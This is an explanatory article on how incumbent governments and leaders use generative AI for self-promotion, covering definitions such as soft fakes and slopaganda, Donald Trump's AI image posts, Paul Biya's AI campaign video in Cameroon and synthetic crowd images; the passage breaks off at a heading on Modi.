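# How governments in power use generative AI to promote themselves

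## What counts as a government promoting itself with generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video. Presidents, ruling parties and military rulers now use it to promote themselves to their own citizens. Examples include pictures of a prime minister as a holy figure, festival greetings in a candidate's cloned voice, and a poorly attended rally made to look full. Some are obvious jokes, and others are meant to deceive. Their makers range from ministry press offices to individual fans. News reports tend to call all of it "deepfakes" or, more recently, "slopaganda", whether or not the government was involved.

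The tools are simple to use. An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows images that four leading models, released between March 2022 and November 2025, made from the same prompt, and the newer images are clearly more realistic. A text-to-video generator makes a moving scene from a prompt. An image-to-video generator animates a still picture, so one official portrait is enough to make a video of a president walking or talking. A voice cloner copies a speaker's voice from recordings and reads any text aloud in it.

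People are bad at recognising AI-generated video and audio. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed viewers silent five-second clips of a single person speaking in public. The viewers caught 52.6% of the synthetic clips, about what guessing would give, and recognised 76.0% of the real ones. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 viewers were 60% accurate overall, catching 79% of the image-to-video clips but only 43% of the text-to-video clips. Voices may be harder still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases, though it adds that fakes combining video, audio and text are easier to detect than text or audio alone.

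Making these clips doesn't require a company's permission either. Shykula's team made many of its clips with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. Each clip took between 3 and 33 minutes on one high-end chip. The team used only these models for clips of official statements because of restrictions in the commercial platforms' terms.

### Incumbents, self-promotion and personality cults

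The incumbent is the leader, party or junta that holds government power. This includes elected presidents and officers who took power in a coup, but not opposition parties, even those that use the same software in the same way.

Self-promotion is state or party communication that goes beyond informing the public and whose main effect is to make the ruler look good. All governments publicise their work, so publicity alone doesn't count. One rough check is to remove the ruler from the item and see what information remains. A notice with a new clinic's opening hours would still inform the public, but a picture of the president in a surgeon's coat, bathed in golden light, would not. Many cases fall in between, and reasonable people will classify them differently.

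A personality cult is larger than ordinary self-promotion. It is organised public praise that presents a ruler as extraordinary, usually with pressure on others to join in. Salisbury University's *Cult of Personality*, a library guide, describes leaders whom propaganda shows as superhuman, wise and incapable of error. Victoria University of Wellington's *Cult of personality* describes the work of the political scientist Xavier Marquez, who studies rulers who survive partly because people are too scared to point out their failings. Marquez uses the term "flattery inflation" for praise that grows until it becomes bizarre.

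Inside Story, an Australian magazine, applies his idea to an elected government. It quotes the US envoy Steve Witkoff, who told Donald Trump at a cabinet meeting that he was the finest candidate in the history of the Nobel Peace Prize. That is inflated flattery, but whether it amounts to a cult depends on what would have happened to a cabinet member who kept quiet, which a transcript can't show. AI images can't show this either, because a generator can produce any amount of praise, but the pressure to give it has to come from people with power over others.

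### Open or hidden, praise or attack

In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) offer the most useful scheme for sorting the material. They define generative propaganda as the use of generative AI to shape public opinion, whether or not anyone is deceived. They conducted 55 interviews with 72 people. In Taiwan, around the January 2024 election, they spoke to "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India, just after the 2024 election, they also spoke to people who make the content, including influencers and political consultants.

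One scheme classifies AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal praises or attacks its subject.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Praises** | Soft fake: a candidate's cloned voice sings a song | Auth fake: a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| **Attacks** | Deep roast: a filter turns the user's face into an angry, scolding candidate | Deepfake: a speech altered to include controversial statements |

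The interviewees had expected mostly deepfakes but saw few, while soft fakes were common. Indian influencers depicted the incumbent prime minister, Narendra Modi, with religious iconography and exaggerated muscles, and put him into a video of a dancing rapper. Ritwick Shrivastav, a consultant, said his team deliberately made a candidate's image more cartoonish so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and that the message still got through. Making the use of AI obvious also protected the makers, who worried about defamation charges and their reputations. This pattern isn't unique to India. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* reports that most political deepfakes in a Purdue University database of incidents aren't meant to mislead, and many are meant to boost a politician.

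Definitions of "deepfake" vary. In ordinary use, a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, even if it flatters them. Daepp and colleagues use the word only for hidden attacks. A video of Modi dancing therefore counts as a deepfake under the Purdue researchers' definition and as a soft fake under that of Daepp's team.

Pawelec et al. object to the word "softfake" altogether. They argue that promotional fakes have great potential for manipulation and deception, and that a gentle name encourages indifference and gets in the way of regulation. Part of this quarrel is about borders, since their list includes flawless avatars of candidates and endorsements from dead people, some of which a viewer could take for real. But part of it is substantive, and here the Indian interviews support them more than one might expect. If an obviously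 fake picture persuades as well as a believable one, then "soft" describes the tone of the thing and says nothing about its effect. (The evidence for that "if" is the word of the consultants who sell such pictures.)

Another limit of the scheme is that its list of actors leaves out governments promoting themselves to their own citizens. Daepp and colleagues list five kinds of actor: nation states, political campaigns, troll groups, influencers and content farms, which build online audiences to earn advertising money or to sell on. They observed nation states only in Taiwan, where the propaganda came from China. The four categories still work for the output of a government promoting itself at home, but the study contains little about how such a government behaves.

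### The narrower meaning of "slopaganda"

In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) joined "propaganda" to "slop", slang for unwanted AI-generated content, to form "slopaganda". Their later slides, also titled *Slopaganda* (Alfano, Klincewicz and Ebrahimi Fard, 2026), tentatively define it as unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs and other attitudes for political ends. They distinguish it from older propaganda by its scale (how much a propagandist can produce), speed (how quickly it travels) and scope (how many people it reaches).

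A single post by a famous politician fits those three marks badly. It has speed and scope but no scale, and the speed and scope owe little to AI. A president who posts one silly picture reaches millions because he is the president, and would have reached them with a hand-drawn cartoon too. AI makes more difference when a thousand accounts post ten thousand varied pictures, because few propagandists could have afforded that many before.

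Journalists use "slopaganda" more loosely. Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* (2026) describes its popular meaning as viral, low-cost AI content that is easy to share. New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* calls Trump, who has posted dozens of AI images and videos, the "slopagandist in chief". The headline of Alfano and Klincewicz's *Lego To Deepfakes* (2026) also refers to a US-Iran "slopaganda" war.

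A strict test of scale would be too narrow for government self-promotion because it would exclude the leader's own post, the one item whose authorship nobody disputes. "Unwanted" is also a poor fit, since supporters who share a heroic portrait of the leader do want it. Roland Meyer, a professor of digital cultures, thinks the appeal lies mainly in identification, the pleasure of seeing one's own worldview confirmed, according to a summary of his columns by DIZH, the Zurich universities' digitalisation initiative. The three marks are most useful as a reminder to count the images, because one soft fake and a flood of them are different phenomena even when the pictures look alike.

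### Who the author is

None of this establishes who is behind an item. In most cases, the author is an official state account, the ruling party, a proxy or an unpaid supporter.

At the state level, an item counts as the government's when a ministry's website, a presidency's verified account or a state broadcaster publishes it, which anyone can check. This proves who published the item, but not who made it. If a press office reposts a picture that a fan generated, the government is still responsible for it.

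Ruling-party material comes through the party's channels or the leader's campaign. The line between party and state matters because researchers and lawmakers often look at only one side of it. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, studied 12,977 US candidates but excluded government (.gov) websites, so their counts don't cover what government departments do. Spending records help only a little in tying an item to a party. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that campaigns may lump AI software together with other tools in their filings, and that free tools leave no entry. Leaders also blur the line by posting from both a personal and an official account in the same week.

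A proxy is a group or account that promotes the ruler while appearing separate from the state or party. A post alone can't show that it came from a proxy, so there has to be evidence of a hidden link, such as a contract, a payment, a leaked instruction or an insider's testimony. Daepp and colleagues found that campaigns in India could hire influencers and pay content farms for posts. One person who paid an operation to comment on her behalf discovered that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed.

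Investigators used to spot hired accounts by their identical wording. An Indian influencer told Daepp's team that sponsored campaigns now use ChatGPT to vary their captions, which keeps fact-checkers from noticing them. Varied wording is therefore weaker evidence than it was that posts are spontaneous. When someone does find coordination, it proves that the posts were organised but doesn't reveal who paid for them.

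An unpaid supporter acts without orders or money from the government. Good evidence of this would be a real person with a history of such posts who can explain how they made the one in question. Usually an investigator can show only that no link to the government has been found, which is weak evidence because a well-run proxy may leave no visible link either. Meyer describes slopaganda as spreading through countless accounts with no identifiable author, which fits a genuine fan movement and a competent fake one equally well. Many cases are therefore best recorded as "unattributed".

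It can also be hard to tell whether AI made an item. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 fact checks by the British charity Full Fact that mentioned possible AI involvement. The fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in 33 cases and almost certain in 13 more. Even professionals examining individual items closely were not always sure, so anyone who claims that a government's feed is "full of AI" should explain how they identified the AI content.

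### Four invented cases

A transport ministry might use an image generator to make a bar chart of new roads, label it as AI-generated and post it. Although the state made the chart with generative AI, it is not self-promotion, because a citizen who reads it learns how much road the country built. The chart becomes self-promotion, even if it is still labelled as AI-generated, when the ministry adds the president's smiling face and truncates the axis so that a small rise looks enormous. The four boxes don't cover the plain chart, since it portrays nobody.

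Suppose a president's official account posts a picture of him as a crowned king on a throne. Nobody mistakes it for a photograph, so it is a soft fake. It is also state-level self-promotion, which makes it about as clear a case as the definitions allow. One picture isn't enough to count as slopaganda, which is distinguished by its scale, and it isn't a personality cult unless others come under pressure to admire it. If an opposition account posts the same file, it becomes a deep roast that portrays him as a would-be tyrant. Anyone who classifies pictures without considering who posted them, and for whom, will get some wrong.

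The third case is harder to classify. A ruling party releases a video of a packed square in which half the people are AI-generated. The party is promoting itself and hiding its use of AI. Under the scheme, hidden praise is an auth fake, but that term describes a portrayal that its subject approved, and invented people cannot approve anything. Daepp and colleagues describe deepfakes as serious depictions of events that did not occur, which fits the video, but their deepfakes attack someone. The ordinary definition of a deepfake doesn't fit either if no real person is in the shot. The scheme therefore has no good name for a flattering lie, which is a serious gap when classifying incumbents' content, because a weak ruler would want false evidence of popularity.

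The last case is a fan who uses a music generator to make a song about the leader's courage and posts it. The song is generative propaganda and helps the incumbent, but it is not self-promotion, because neither the state nor the party was involved. That changes if the party pays for the fan's next song, which makes the fan a proxy, or if the presidency shares the song, which makes the state its publisher. It is similarly uncertain whether the AI songs and videos that celebrate Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, count as self-promotion.

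### Propaganda for foreigners

Much of the best-known material from 2026 falls outside the subject because its makers aimed it at other countries. During the war that began that February, pro-Iran groups made polished AI memes in English. *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the groups were trying to stir up opposition to the war, and that analysts believed they had links to the government in Tehran. EBU Spotlight's *Slopaganda* traced viral content that Iran spread through influencers and its embassies. Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained* cites press reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had found over half a million AI-made or doctored posts from a Chinese campaign in early 2025.

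Campaigns aimed at foreign audiences use the same tools, and sometimes the same proxies, as self-promotion at home. Some are covert influence operations, which hide who is behind them in order to sway opinion, but a government can also run those against its own citizens. The intended audience therefore separates the two, rather than secrecy or authorship, and the clues to it are language, platform and subject. The Iranian videos praise Iran by exaggerating its military strength, but they do so in English rap, with Lego figures and jokes about American scandals, which suggests a foreign audience. A Persian version shown to Iranians on state television would count as self-promotion.

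## How does the White House use AI images of Donald Trump?

Donald Trump's feed is a good first case because several newsrooms have counted his AI posts and explained their methods. His administration publishes AI images through his own account, the White House's accounts and those of government departments.

### From late 2022 to Labor Day 2026

*How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies and Rouse Supporters* (2025), a New York Times review of his posts, found that Trump began posting AI images in late 2022, when most generators still produced obvious fakes. He began posting them regularly during his campaign to return to office. Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025) reproduces a picture he posted in 2024 of his opponent, Kamala Harris, as a communist dictator at a rally. Weeks later he posted one of the singer Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam and falsely claimed that she had endorsed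 him; she later endorsed Harris. After a debate in which he repeated a baseless story about Haitian immigrants eating pets, he posted many pictures of himself hugging cats, ducks and dogs. Supporters made some of these images. NPR (2024) traced a picture of Trump riding a lion to a fan who had posted it on X before he did.

Trump held no office then, so these posts were a challenger's propaganda. From 20 January 2025 they were an incumbent's.

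In the best-known count, the Times found at least 62 AI posts on Trump's Truth Social account between late 2022 and October 2025. The reporters used AI-detection tools and checked the results by eye. They left out posts they couldn't clearly identify as AI and real videos that had only been passed through an AI filter. At least 21 of the posts showed fantastical versions of Trump, at least 19 supported his 2024 campaign, at least 14 attacked opponents, and at least seven promoted his policies or mocked criticism of them.

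In *The AI president*, published the same week by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) counted only AI posts from Trump's second term. She found 36 on his account, of which 21 glorified him or his administration, 12 degraded opponents and three pushed a policy message. She also found at least 14 on the White House's X account, which the Times had not counted.

A later Financial Times analysis, which The Irish Times (2026) republished in May, found at least 75 AI posts on Truth Social since the start of that year. The reporters thought their method was likely to miss some.

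| Who counted | Account | Period | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Trump on Truth Social | Late 2022 to October 2025 | At least 62 |
| Tuquero | Trump on Truth Social | January to October 2025 | 36 |
| Tuquero | White House on X | January to October 2025 | At least 14 |
| Financial Times | Trump on Truth Social | January to late May 2026 | At least 75 |

Trump posted more AI images in under five months of 2026 than in the almost three years before. Most of the increase came in May, when he posted 57 in the first three weeks, compared with eight in all of April.

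He was posting more of everything by then, but that explains only a little of the jump. NPR's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) counted 2,249 posts of all kinds from January to April, and the Financial Times counted more than 2,700 up to its cut-off in May. Subtracting one from the other leaves roughly 450 posts for those three weeks in May, so about one in eight used AI. In April it was fewer than one in fifty. (The two newsrooms collected their data separately, so this is only a rough estimate.)

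The Daily Beast counted 861 posts overall in May and 681 in June, and *Trump, 80, Slips Into AI Fantasy in 37-Post Spree* (Forster, 2026) put the August total above 1,000. These totals include every news clip and endorsement, so they don't show how many AI images were posted.

Over Labor Day weekend in September 2026, Trump posted dozens of AI images. Forster counted 37 posts of all kinds on the Sunday alone. In one image, Trump rode a horse beside George Washington, who gazed up at him. Others showed him commanding robot soldiers, sitting at the helm of a spaceship, leaning out of a McDonald's drive-through window and driving a truck. Salon's *GIVE THEM NIGHTMARES* (2026) reports that the White House's X account also posted a video overnight of him as the superhero Green Lantern, whose ring conjured a border wall, factories and military forces.

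Some of these scenes had appeared before, so an image may not be a response to the day's news. Gizmodo's *Trump's Ten-Hour AI Social Media Bender Sparks Fresh Fears of Cognitive Decline* took a picture of Trump on a warship, watching burning vessels through binoculars, as a reference to that weekend's fighting in the Persian Gulf, but the Financial Times had described a picture just like it from 9 May. The scene of Washington on horseback had also appeared in late May or early June.

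AFP's *Strategic distraction?* (2026) quotes two explanations for why Trump shares so many AI images of himself. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press argues that they divert attention from the war with Iran and from rising prices. Todd Belt, a political scientist, thinks Trump is flooding the public with images that make him look "large and in charge" because he has failed to solve his problems. Both explanations fit the timing, since the midterm elections were approaching. But many of the images are about the war itself, so Belt's explanation fits better: they present the war in a flattering way instead of drawing attention away from it. The number of images may also have grown simply because the tools improved and supporters sent him more pictures.

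### What the pictures show

Some of the images present Trump as a king or a religious figure. In February 2025 he likened himself to a king on Truth Social, and less than an hour later the White House's X account published an AI picture of him as one, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him. We keep clicking*. The picture looked like a Time magazine cover, with a crown and the words "Long Live The King". On 2 May 2025, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died, both accounts showed Trump in papal robes. A picture of him as Jesus followed in April 2026. New Lines describes him in a white robe and red sash, holding an orb of light and reaching towards a man's forehead as if to heal him, with an American flag and a bald eagle.

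Images of Trump as a warrior or superhero are more common. They have shown him as Superman, as a Star Wars character and, in September 2025, as a figure from the film *Apocalypse Now*. That last image was titled "Chipocalypse Now" and appeared while he was considering sending the National Guard to Chicago. An image from January 2026 shows him planting an American flag in Greenland, and another shows him holding a machine gun above the caption "NO MORE MR NICE GUY".

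Joe Biden's White House did something similar on a smaller scale. Boak (2026), in *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy*, recalls that it embraced a meme of Biden with lasers for eyes, which suggested power and focus when voters were asking about his age. Trump turned 80 in 2026 and faces the same questions, so the motive may well be similar. But Biden's team had one recurring joke with a recognisable source in internet culture, while Trump's account has produced dozens of new characters and mixed them with threats against real places.

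A third group shows achievements that haven't happened. In February 2025 Trump posted a video of Gaza rebuilt as a beach resort with a golden statue of himself. When critics called it insulting, the White House replied that "Trump is a visionary". He has also shared an image of a Trump Tower on the moon and renderings of a triumphal arch he wants to build in Washington. In October 2025, after failing to win the Nobel Peace Prize, he reposted a picture of himself wearing the medal. The Israeli prime minister's account had published it first.

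The arch renderings are the mildest of these, because even without Trump's name they would tell citizens what the government hoped to build. A picture that presents unfinished work as finished is more serious. In October 2026 Trump posted before-and-after photographs of a White House column to show off restoration work. gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo* (2026) reports that Google's detection tool flagged the "after" picture as made or edited with OpenAI's software, and that the steps beside the column didn't match those in the "before" picture. If the detection tool is right, the president used AI to fake the result of a small public works project.

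Most of the rest ridicule his opponents. On 18 October 2025, during the nationwide "No Kings" protests, Trump posted a video of himself in a crown, flying a fighter jet and dumping excrement on the demonstrators. His most shared AI post of 2025, by Tuquero's October tally, showed Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, in a sombrero and moustache, and gave Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, a fake voice. In July 2025 he shared a video of federal agents arresting Barack Obama, which never happened.

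The jet video shows that praise and attack are hard to separate in practice, since it flatters the pilot and insults the people below in the same few seconds. Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, told the Financial Times that authoritarian state media also combine the two, glorifying the leader while constructing an enemy. He thinks AI makes this faster.

### The posts that came down

At least three AI posts disappeared from Trump's account after he published them, and the explanations have little in common.

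In September 2025 Trump posted a fake Fox News report that showed him promoting "medbeds", nonexistent beds that an online conspiracy theory claims can cure all diseases. When reporters asked what he had meant by it, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that he had seen the video, posted it and taken it down, and that he had a right to do so because it was his social media. She didn't say whether he had known that the video was fake, although he presumably knew that he hadn't given the speech.

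In February 2026, Trump's account posted a video about the 2020 election that ended by showing Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt first told reporters to stop their "fake outrage". The White House later said a staff member had posted the video in error. Trump said he had looked at the beginning and it was fine, and he didn't apologise. These accounts conflict unless both he and the staff member handled the post, which is possible.

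The AI image of Trump as Jesus was taken down after Christian conservatives objected. The former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene denounced it, and an official inside the administration told The Washington Post that it was "sacrilegious at best". Trump said he had thought the figure was a doctor "making people better", though it wore robes and had light coming out of its hands.

The explanations given for the posts that failed were ignorance, haste and misreading. Trump himself did not defend the Obama and Jesus posts as jokes, though the administration often uses that defence elsewhere. It would have been hard to use with supporters who were themselves offended.

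### Personal, White House and departmental accounts

Trump's account on Truth Social, his own platform, had 12.6 million followers in May 2026. It isn't clear how many of the posts he makes himself. Leavitt told NPR that staff publish some of them from material he approved the day before. His assistant Natalie Harp often brings him printed drafts, some adapted from other people's accounts. NBC News' *On Truth Social, Trump has embraced AI media to attack foes* found that about two-thirds of his AI items in 2025 were direct posts and the rest were reposts, and that many or most seemed to come from other people. Trump said that he had nothing to do with the pope picture, though his own account and the White House's had both posted it.

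Trump also uses his personal Truth Social account for official announcements, which appear in the same feed as the memes. NPR classified 98 of the posts from January to April 2026 as announcements, including a video in which Trump said the United States had bombed Iran, and the nomination of a homeland security secretary. In a poll from around the 2024 election, 6% of people used Truth Social for news at least weekly, compared with 30% for X. Trump's licensing agreement with his company generally required him to post there first and wait six hours before posting the same thing elsewhere, though NPR couldn't confirm that it was still in force. Many of his AI posts eventually appear on X, where he had 109.5 million followers in late 2025.

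The White House's X account clearly belongs to the state and carries the grey tick that X reserves for governments. Its AI posts include the king cover, the Superman image, the Green Lantern video and an April 2025 poster of Trump and Vice President JD Vance in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The account also mocks opponents. It posted a picture of Senator Elizabeth Warren as a weeping Eva Perón after she criticised Trump's support for Argentina's president. Boak reports that staff make some of the material, including a "Tetris" imitation called "Build the Wall", and take other items from the large online network of Trump's supporters.

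Government departments also post AI images. In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security posted an AI image of alligators in caps bearing the initials of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, to publicise a detention centre in the Florida Everglades that officials call "Alligator Alcatraz". Two months later the Department of Labor published a poster of a strong young man, artificially aged to look like mid-century propaganda, with a link to its apprenticeship programme. Neither shows Trump. The Labor poster at least shows readers where to apply, whereas the alligator image gives no information and exists to make a harsh policy look fun. Such images promote the government's attitude more than its leader, and counts of the AI images on Trump's own feed don't include them.

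### The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

In January 2026 the authorities arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest in Minnesota. The account of Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest. The official White House account then posted a copy altered to show Levy Armstrong in tears. According to Associated Press' *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), after critics pointed out the change, Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote on X that the "memes will continue", and Abigail Jackson, a deputy press secretary, shared a post that mocked the criticism.

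The White House had done this before, in July 2025, when its account altered a picture of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman who had criticised immigration raids, so that he appeared to cry. That post included the nickname "Cryin' Jimmy" and a joke about drugs, and Gomez is a politician with a large platform of his own. The arrest photograph is more serious because the government arrested the woman, held the genuine picture, and published a false one of how she had behaved in custody. It is also one of the few items in this material that fits the narrow definition of a deepfake, a hidden use of AI to attack someone. It promotes Trump only indirectly, by making an opponent of his immigration policy look broken.

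David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, objected to Dorr calling the picture a meme. He thought the label looked like an attempt to pass the picture off as a joke, like the administration's earlier cartoons, and so escape criticism for publishing manipulated media. The purpose of the arrest picture seemed to him "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons. The word "meme" here covers both a drawing of Trump as a Jedi and a doctored news photograph.

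Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, answered that people who are constantly online would recognise the picture as a meme at once. Grandparents might not, he said, but because it looked real they would ask their children about it. This is an odd defence, because he concedes that some viewers will take the picture for real at first and assumes that they all have a relative to ask.

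### Is it only a joke?

Trump and his allies were defending such images as jokes before the arrest photograph. In May 2025, when asked about Catholics who disliked the picture of him as pope, Trump said "They can't take a joke?" and added that somebody had made it in fun. That July the White House posted that the Constitution doesn't forbid "banger memes". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the jet video satire. Supporters also say the exaggeration is meant to bait critics, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump floods Truth Social with AI images targeting Iran*.

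Most of the pictures plainly don't deceive anyone, since nobody believes that Trump owns a magic ring. But that defence doesn't address their other effects. New Lines argues that viewers of the jet video know he wasn't flying and still take from it what they already believed, that he is the kind of president who would. A joke picture can still portray him as a king. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication professor at Rutgers University, points out that the defence is convenient because the videos attract attention and the president can say they were parody if anyone asks.

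People do take some of the images literally. When Trump posted the fake arrest of Obama, a few users replied to ask whether it had happened. A handful of comments is thin evidence, but the realistic posts are hard to explain as jokes. On the same Labor Day weekend as the robots, his account posted a lifelike AI picture of the actor Robert De Niro, a well-known critic of his, in a "Trump Is My President" shirt. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Robert De Niro With 'Trump Is My President' Shirt* (2026) identified it as fake. Some readers who knew De Niro's views will have laughed, but to anyone who didn't, the picture was a false endorsement, much like the one attributed to Taylor Swift in 2024.

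The most serious confusion came a week earlier. In late August 2026, hours after the United States and Iran had exchanged fire for the first time since July, Trump posted videos of explosions on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and wrote that it was being "blown to smithereens". Stewart and Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters that it wasn't clear whether this was a threat or a real attack in progress. They knew the footage was AI-generated, but couldn't rule out an attack because Trump has the power to order one. Al-Monitor (2026) later confirmed that no such attack had taken place.

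Vance told reporters that the president "likes to switch it up" online and had meant the post as a message to Iran. He did not call it a joke. In remarks that PBS carried, he added that Trump would be the first to say he doesn't announce military action on social media, though Trump had announced the bombing of Iran on Truth Social six months before.

An AI label would remove much of this doubt with almost no downside. It wouldn't spoil the Green Lantern post, and it would have prevented the confusion over the column and De Niro. NBC News found that Trump's AI posts rarely have one.

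Trump also uses the possibility of AI fakery to cast doubt on unwelcome images. In July 2026, a Fox News reporter asked him about photographs of what appeared to be American missile fragments at an Iranian school where a strike had killed well over a hundred people. He replied that the images might be AI-generated. Novak (2026), in *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI*, found no evidence that they were. In September 2025, Trump had said the same about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, although his own officials had already told Time magazine that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He told reporters that if something really bad happened, maybe he would just have to blame AI.

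## How do leaders use AI avatars, cloned voices and synthetic crowds?

Donald Trump is almost always in public view, and his AI pictures add fantasy to that presence. Other leaders use the same software to make up for something they lack. A president who is abroad or too frail to campaign can appear as an avatar. One who can't speak the language of many of his voters can address them in it with a cloned voice, and one with fewer supporters than he would like people to think can generate a crowd.

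An AI avatar is a computer-generated figure that speaks or appears on screen, and it can be a copy of a real leader or an invented person. To dub a leader's speech into a new language, software transcribes it, translates the text and reads the translation aloud in a clone of the leader's voice. Better software also redraws the mouth to match the new words. An invented presenter is easier to make, because companies sell ready-made figures that read out whatever the customer types. A synthetic crowd is an AI-made image or video of supporters who were not there. A campaign can generate one from a written description or add people to a real photograph of a half-empty square.

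Leaders used stand-ins long before generative AI. In India's 2014 election, Narendra Modi addressed distant rallies as a hologram, but he still had to give the speech himself, which he wouldn't need to do with generative AI.

### The campaign Paul Biya missed

Paul Biya, president of Cameroon since 1982 and, at 92, the world's oldest head of state, sought an eighth term in the election of 12 October 2025. A few days before the official campaign opened on Saturday 27 September, he flew to Europe for what his cabinet called a "brief private stay". BBC Pidgin's *Paul Biya use AI-generated video to market imsef* (2025) reports that his official X account posted an AI-generated video about his achievements on the day the campaign opened, while his ministers travelled the country campaigning for him.

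Atabong (2025), in *Cameroon's Biya launches AI-powered re-election bid*, describes a glossy two-minute montage that mixes AI-made backdrops, idealised shots of crowds and near-perfect renderings of construction projects. Some of the AI footage illustrates Biya's concern for women and young people. Biya appears signing documents and looks livelier than he did at his recent, rare public appearances. Atabong doesn't say whether the team generated the crowds entirely with AI or improved pictures of real ones. He mentions no AI label either, though viewers could tell without one that the video used AI.

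People noticed the AI at once and were annoyed by the laziness of using it. Julien Essome Elockiss commented under Biya's Facebook post that if the campaign couldn't take real pictures by now, "then there is a problem". Others called it "metaverse politics" and said the AI was meant to disguise the president's age and long absences. The headline of Moutila (2025), in *Cameroun*, used the phrase "campagne fantôme" (phantom campaign). Nobody in these reports complains of having been fooled. The video, which was meant to cover for Biya's absence, got people talking about it.

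The comparison with his rivals made this worse. A week before the vote, every candidate except Biya had been touring the country, according to The EastAfrican's *Paul Biya, the presidential candidate who doesn't hold campaign rallies* (2025). He held his first rally on 7 October, five days before the vote, at a stadium in the northern city of Maroua. It was his first public appearance since May. Akua, in *Cameroon’s 92-year-old President Biya Makes Rare Public Appearance* (2025), reports that he spoke for 25 minutes about youth, women and infrastructure, as the video had. But he also told the audience that he knew of "the unfulfilled expectations that make you doubt the future", which the video did not mention.

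The organisers had expected nearly 25,000 people, but AFP's reporters at the stadium estimated that a few hundred came, according to Channels TV's *92-Year-Old Paul Biya Makes First Election Campaign Appearance In Cameroon* (2025). Two days later, thousands turned out in the same city for Issa Tchiroma Bakary, a former minister who had become Biya's main challenger, according to Africanews' *Thousands rally for change ahead of Cameroon’s Presidential Election* (2025).

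The backlash to the video may explain why Biya hurried out to campaign, but the north's many voters probably explain why he chose Maroua. BBC News' *Can the world's oldest president keep his title and woo a nation* (2025) says that the backlash sent him rushing north when he got home, though it doesn't quote anyone from his team saying so. The EastAfrican's *Why Biya holds just a single campaign rally* (2025) says the northern part of the country has 2.7 million voters, about a third of the total, and both Tchiroma and another former ally, Bello Bouba Maigari, were strong there.

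Biya won with 53.7% of the vote to Tchiroma's 35.2%, according to the official count reported in International IDEA's *Cameroon* (2025). Tchiroma had already declared himself the winner. By 28 October, Human Rights Watch (2025) had reported at least four deaths, allegedly caused by the security forces, and hundreds of arrests.

That result doesn't show how the video affected voters, because the authorities had barred Maurice Kamto, the runner-up in 2018, from standing, and critics have long accused election officials of favouring Biya. Many voters may never have seen the video. *Disinformation Surge* (Esong, 2025) cites a 2024 report that only 43.9% of Cameroonians were online that year. Still, Biya's case shows that an AI substitute can embarrass a ruler.

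### Fake crowds on the other side

At least one of Biya's opponents seems to have faked crowds as well. The OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Used in 2025 Cameroon Presidential Election*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that political parties, including the opposition Social Democratic Front, used AI to fake images of large crowds at campaign events, and that the images spread widely on social media. The source is weak because AI wrote the entry's summary, which names no other party and doesn't say how anyone established that the images were fake.

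The Social Democratic Front had real events to photograph. Its candidate, Joshua Osih, opened his campaign in the city of Bamenda on 27 September. Hilltopvoices' *Campaign Pulse 2025* (2025), a local account, describes party officials appearing on radio and television that morning, followed by a launch that drew on emotion and culture. If the party faked crowds too, it probably did so to look bigger than it was.

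Pictures of crowds mattered in this election because people doubt the official count and have few other ways to tell what voters think. Afrique XXI describes how Tchiroma's support surged in the last week of the campaign, and how images of the crowds at his rallies suggested that he was gaining ground in the north. Every party therefore has a reason to fake such pictures and to call its rivals' pictures fake.

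In February 2025, a Facebook page in the Philippines posted ten photographs of huge crowds cheering Senate candidates from the party of former president Rodrigo Duterte. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) reports that an AI-detection tool rated all but one as probably AI-generated. Neither the page nor the candidates belonged to the government. In the United States, in August 2024, Trump claimed that AI had generated a picture of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit. Michigan Public's *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally was* (2024) explains that the crowd was real. Trump was a challenger then, but an incumbent could dismiss an opponent's rally in the same way and have state television repeat the claim.

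### Modi in languages he doesn't speak

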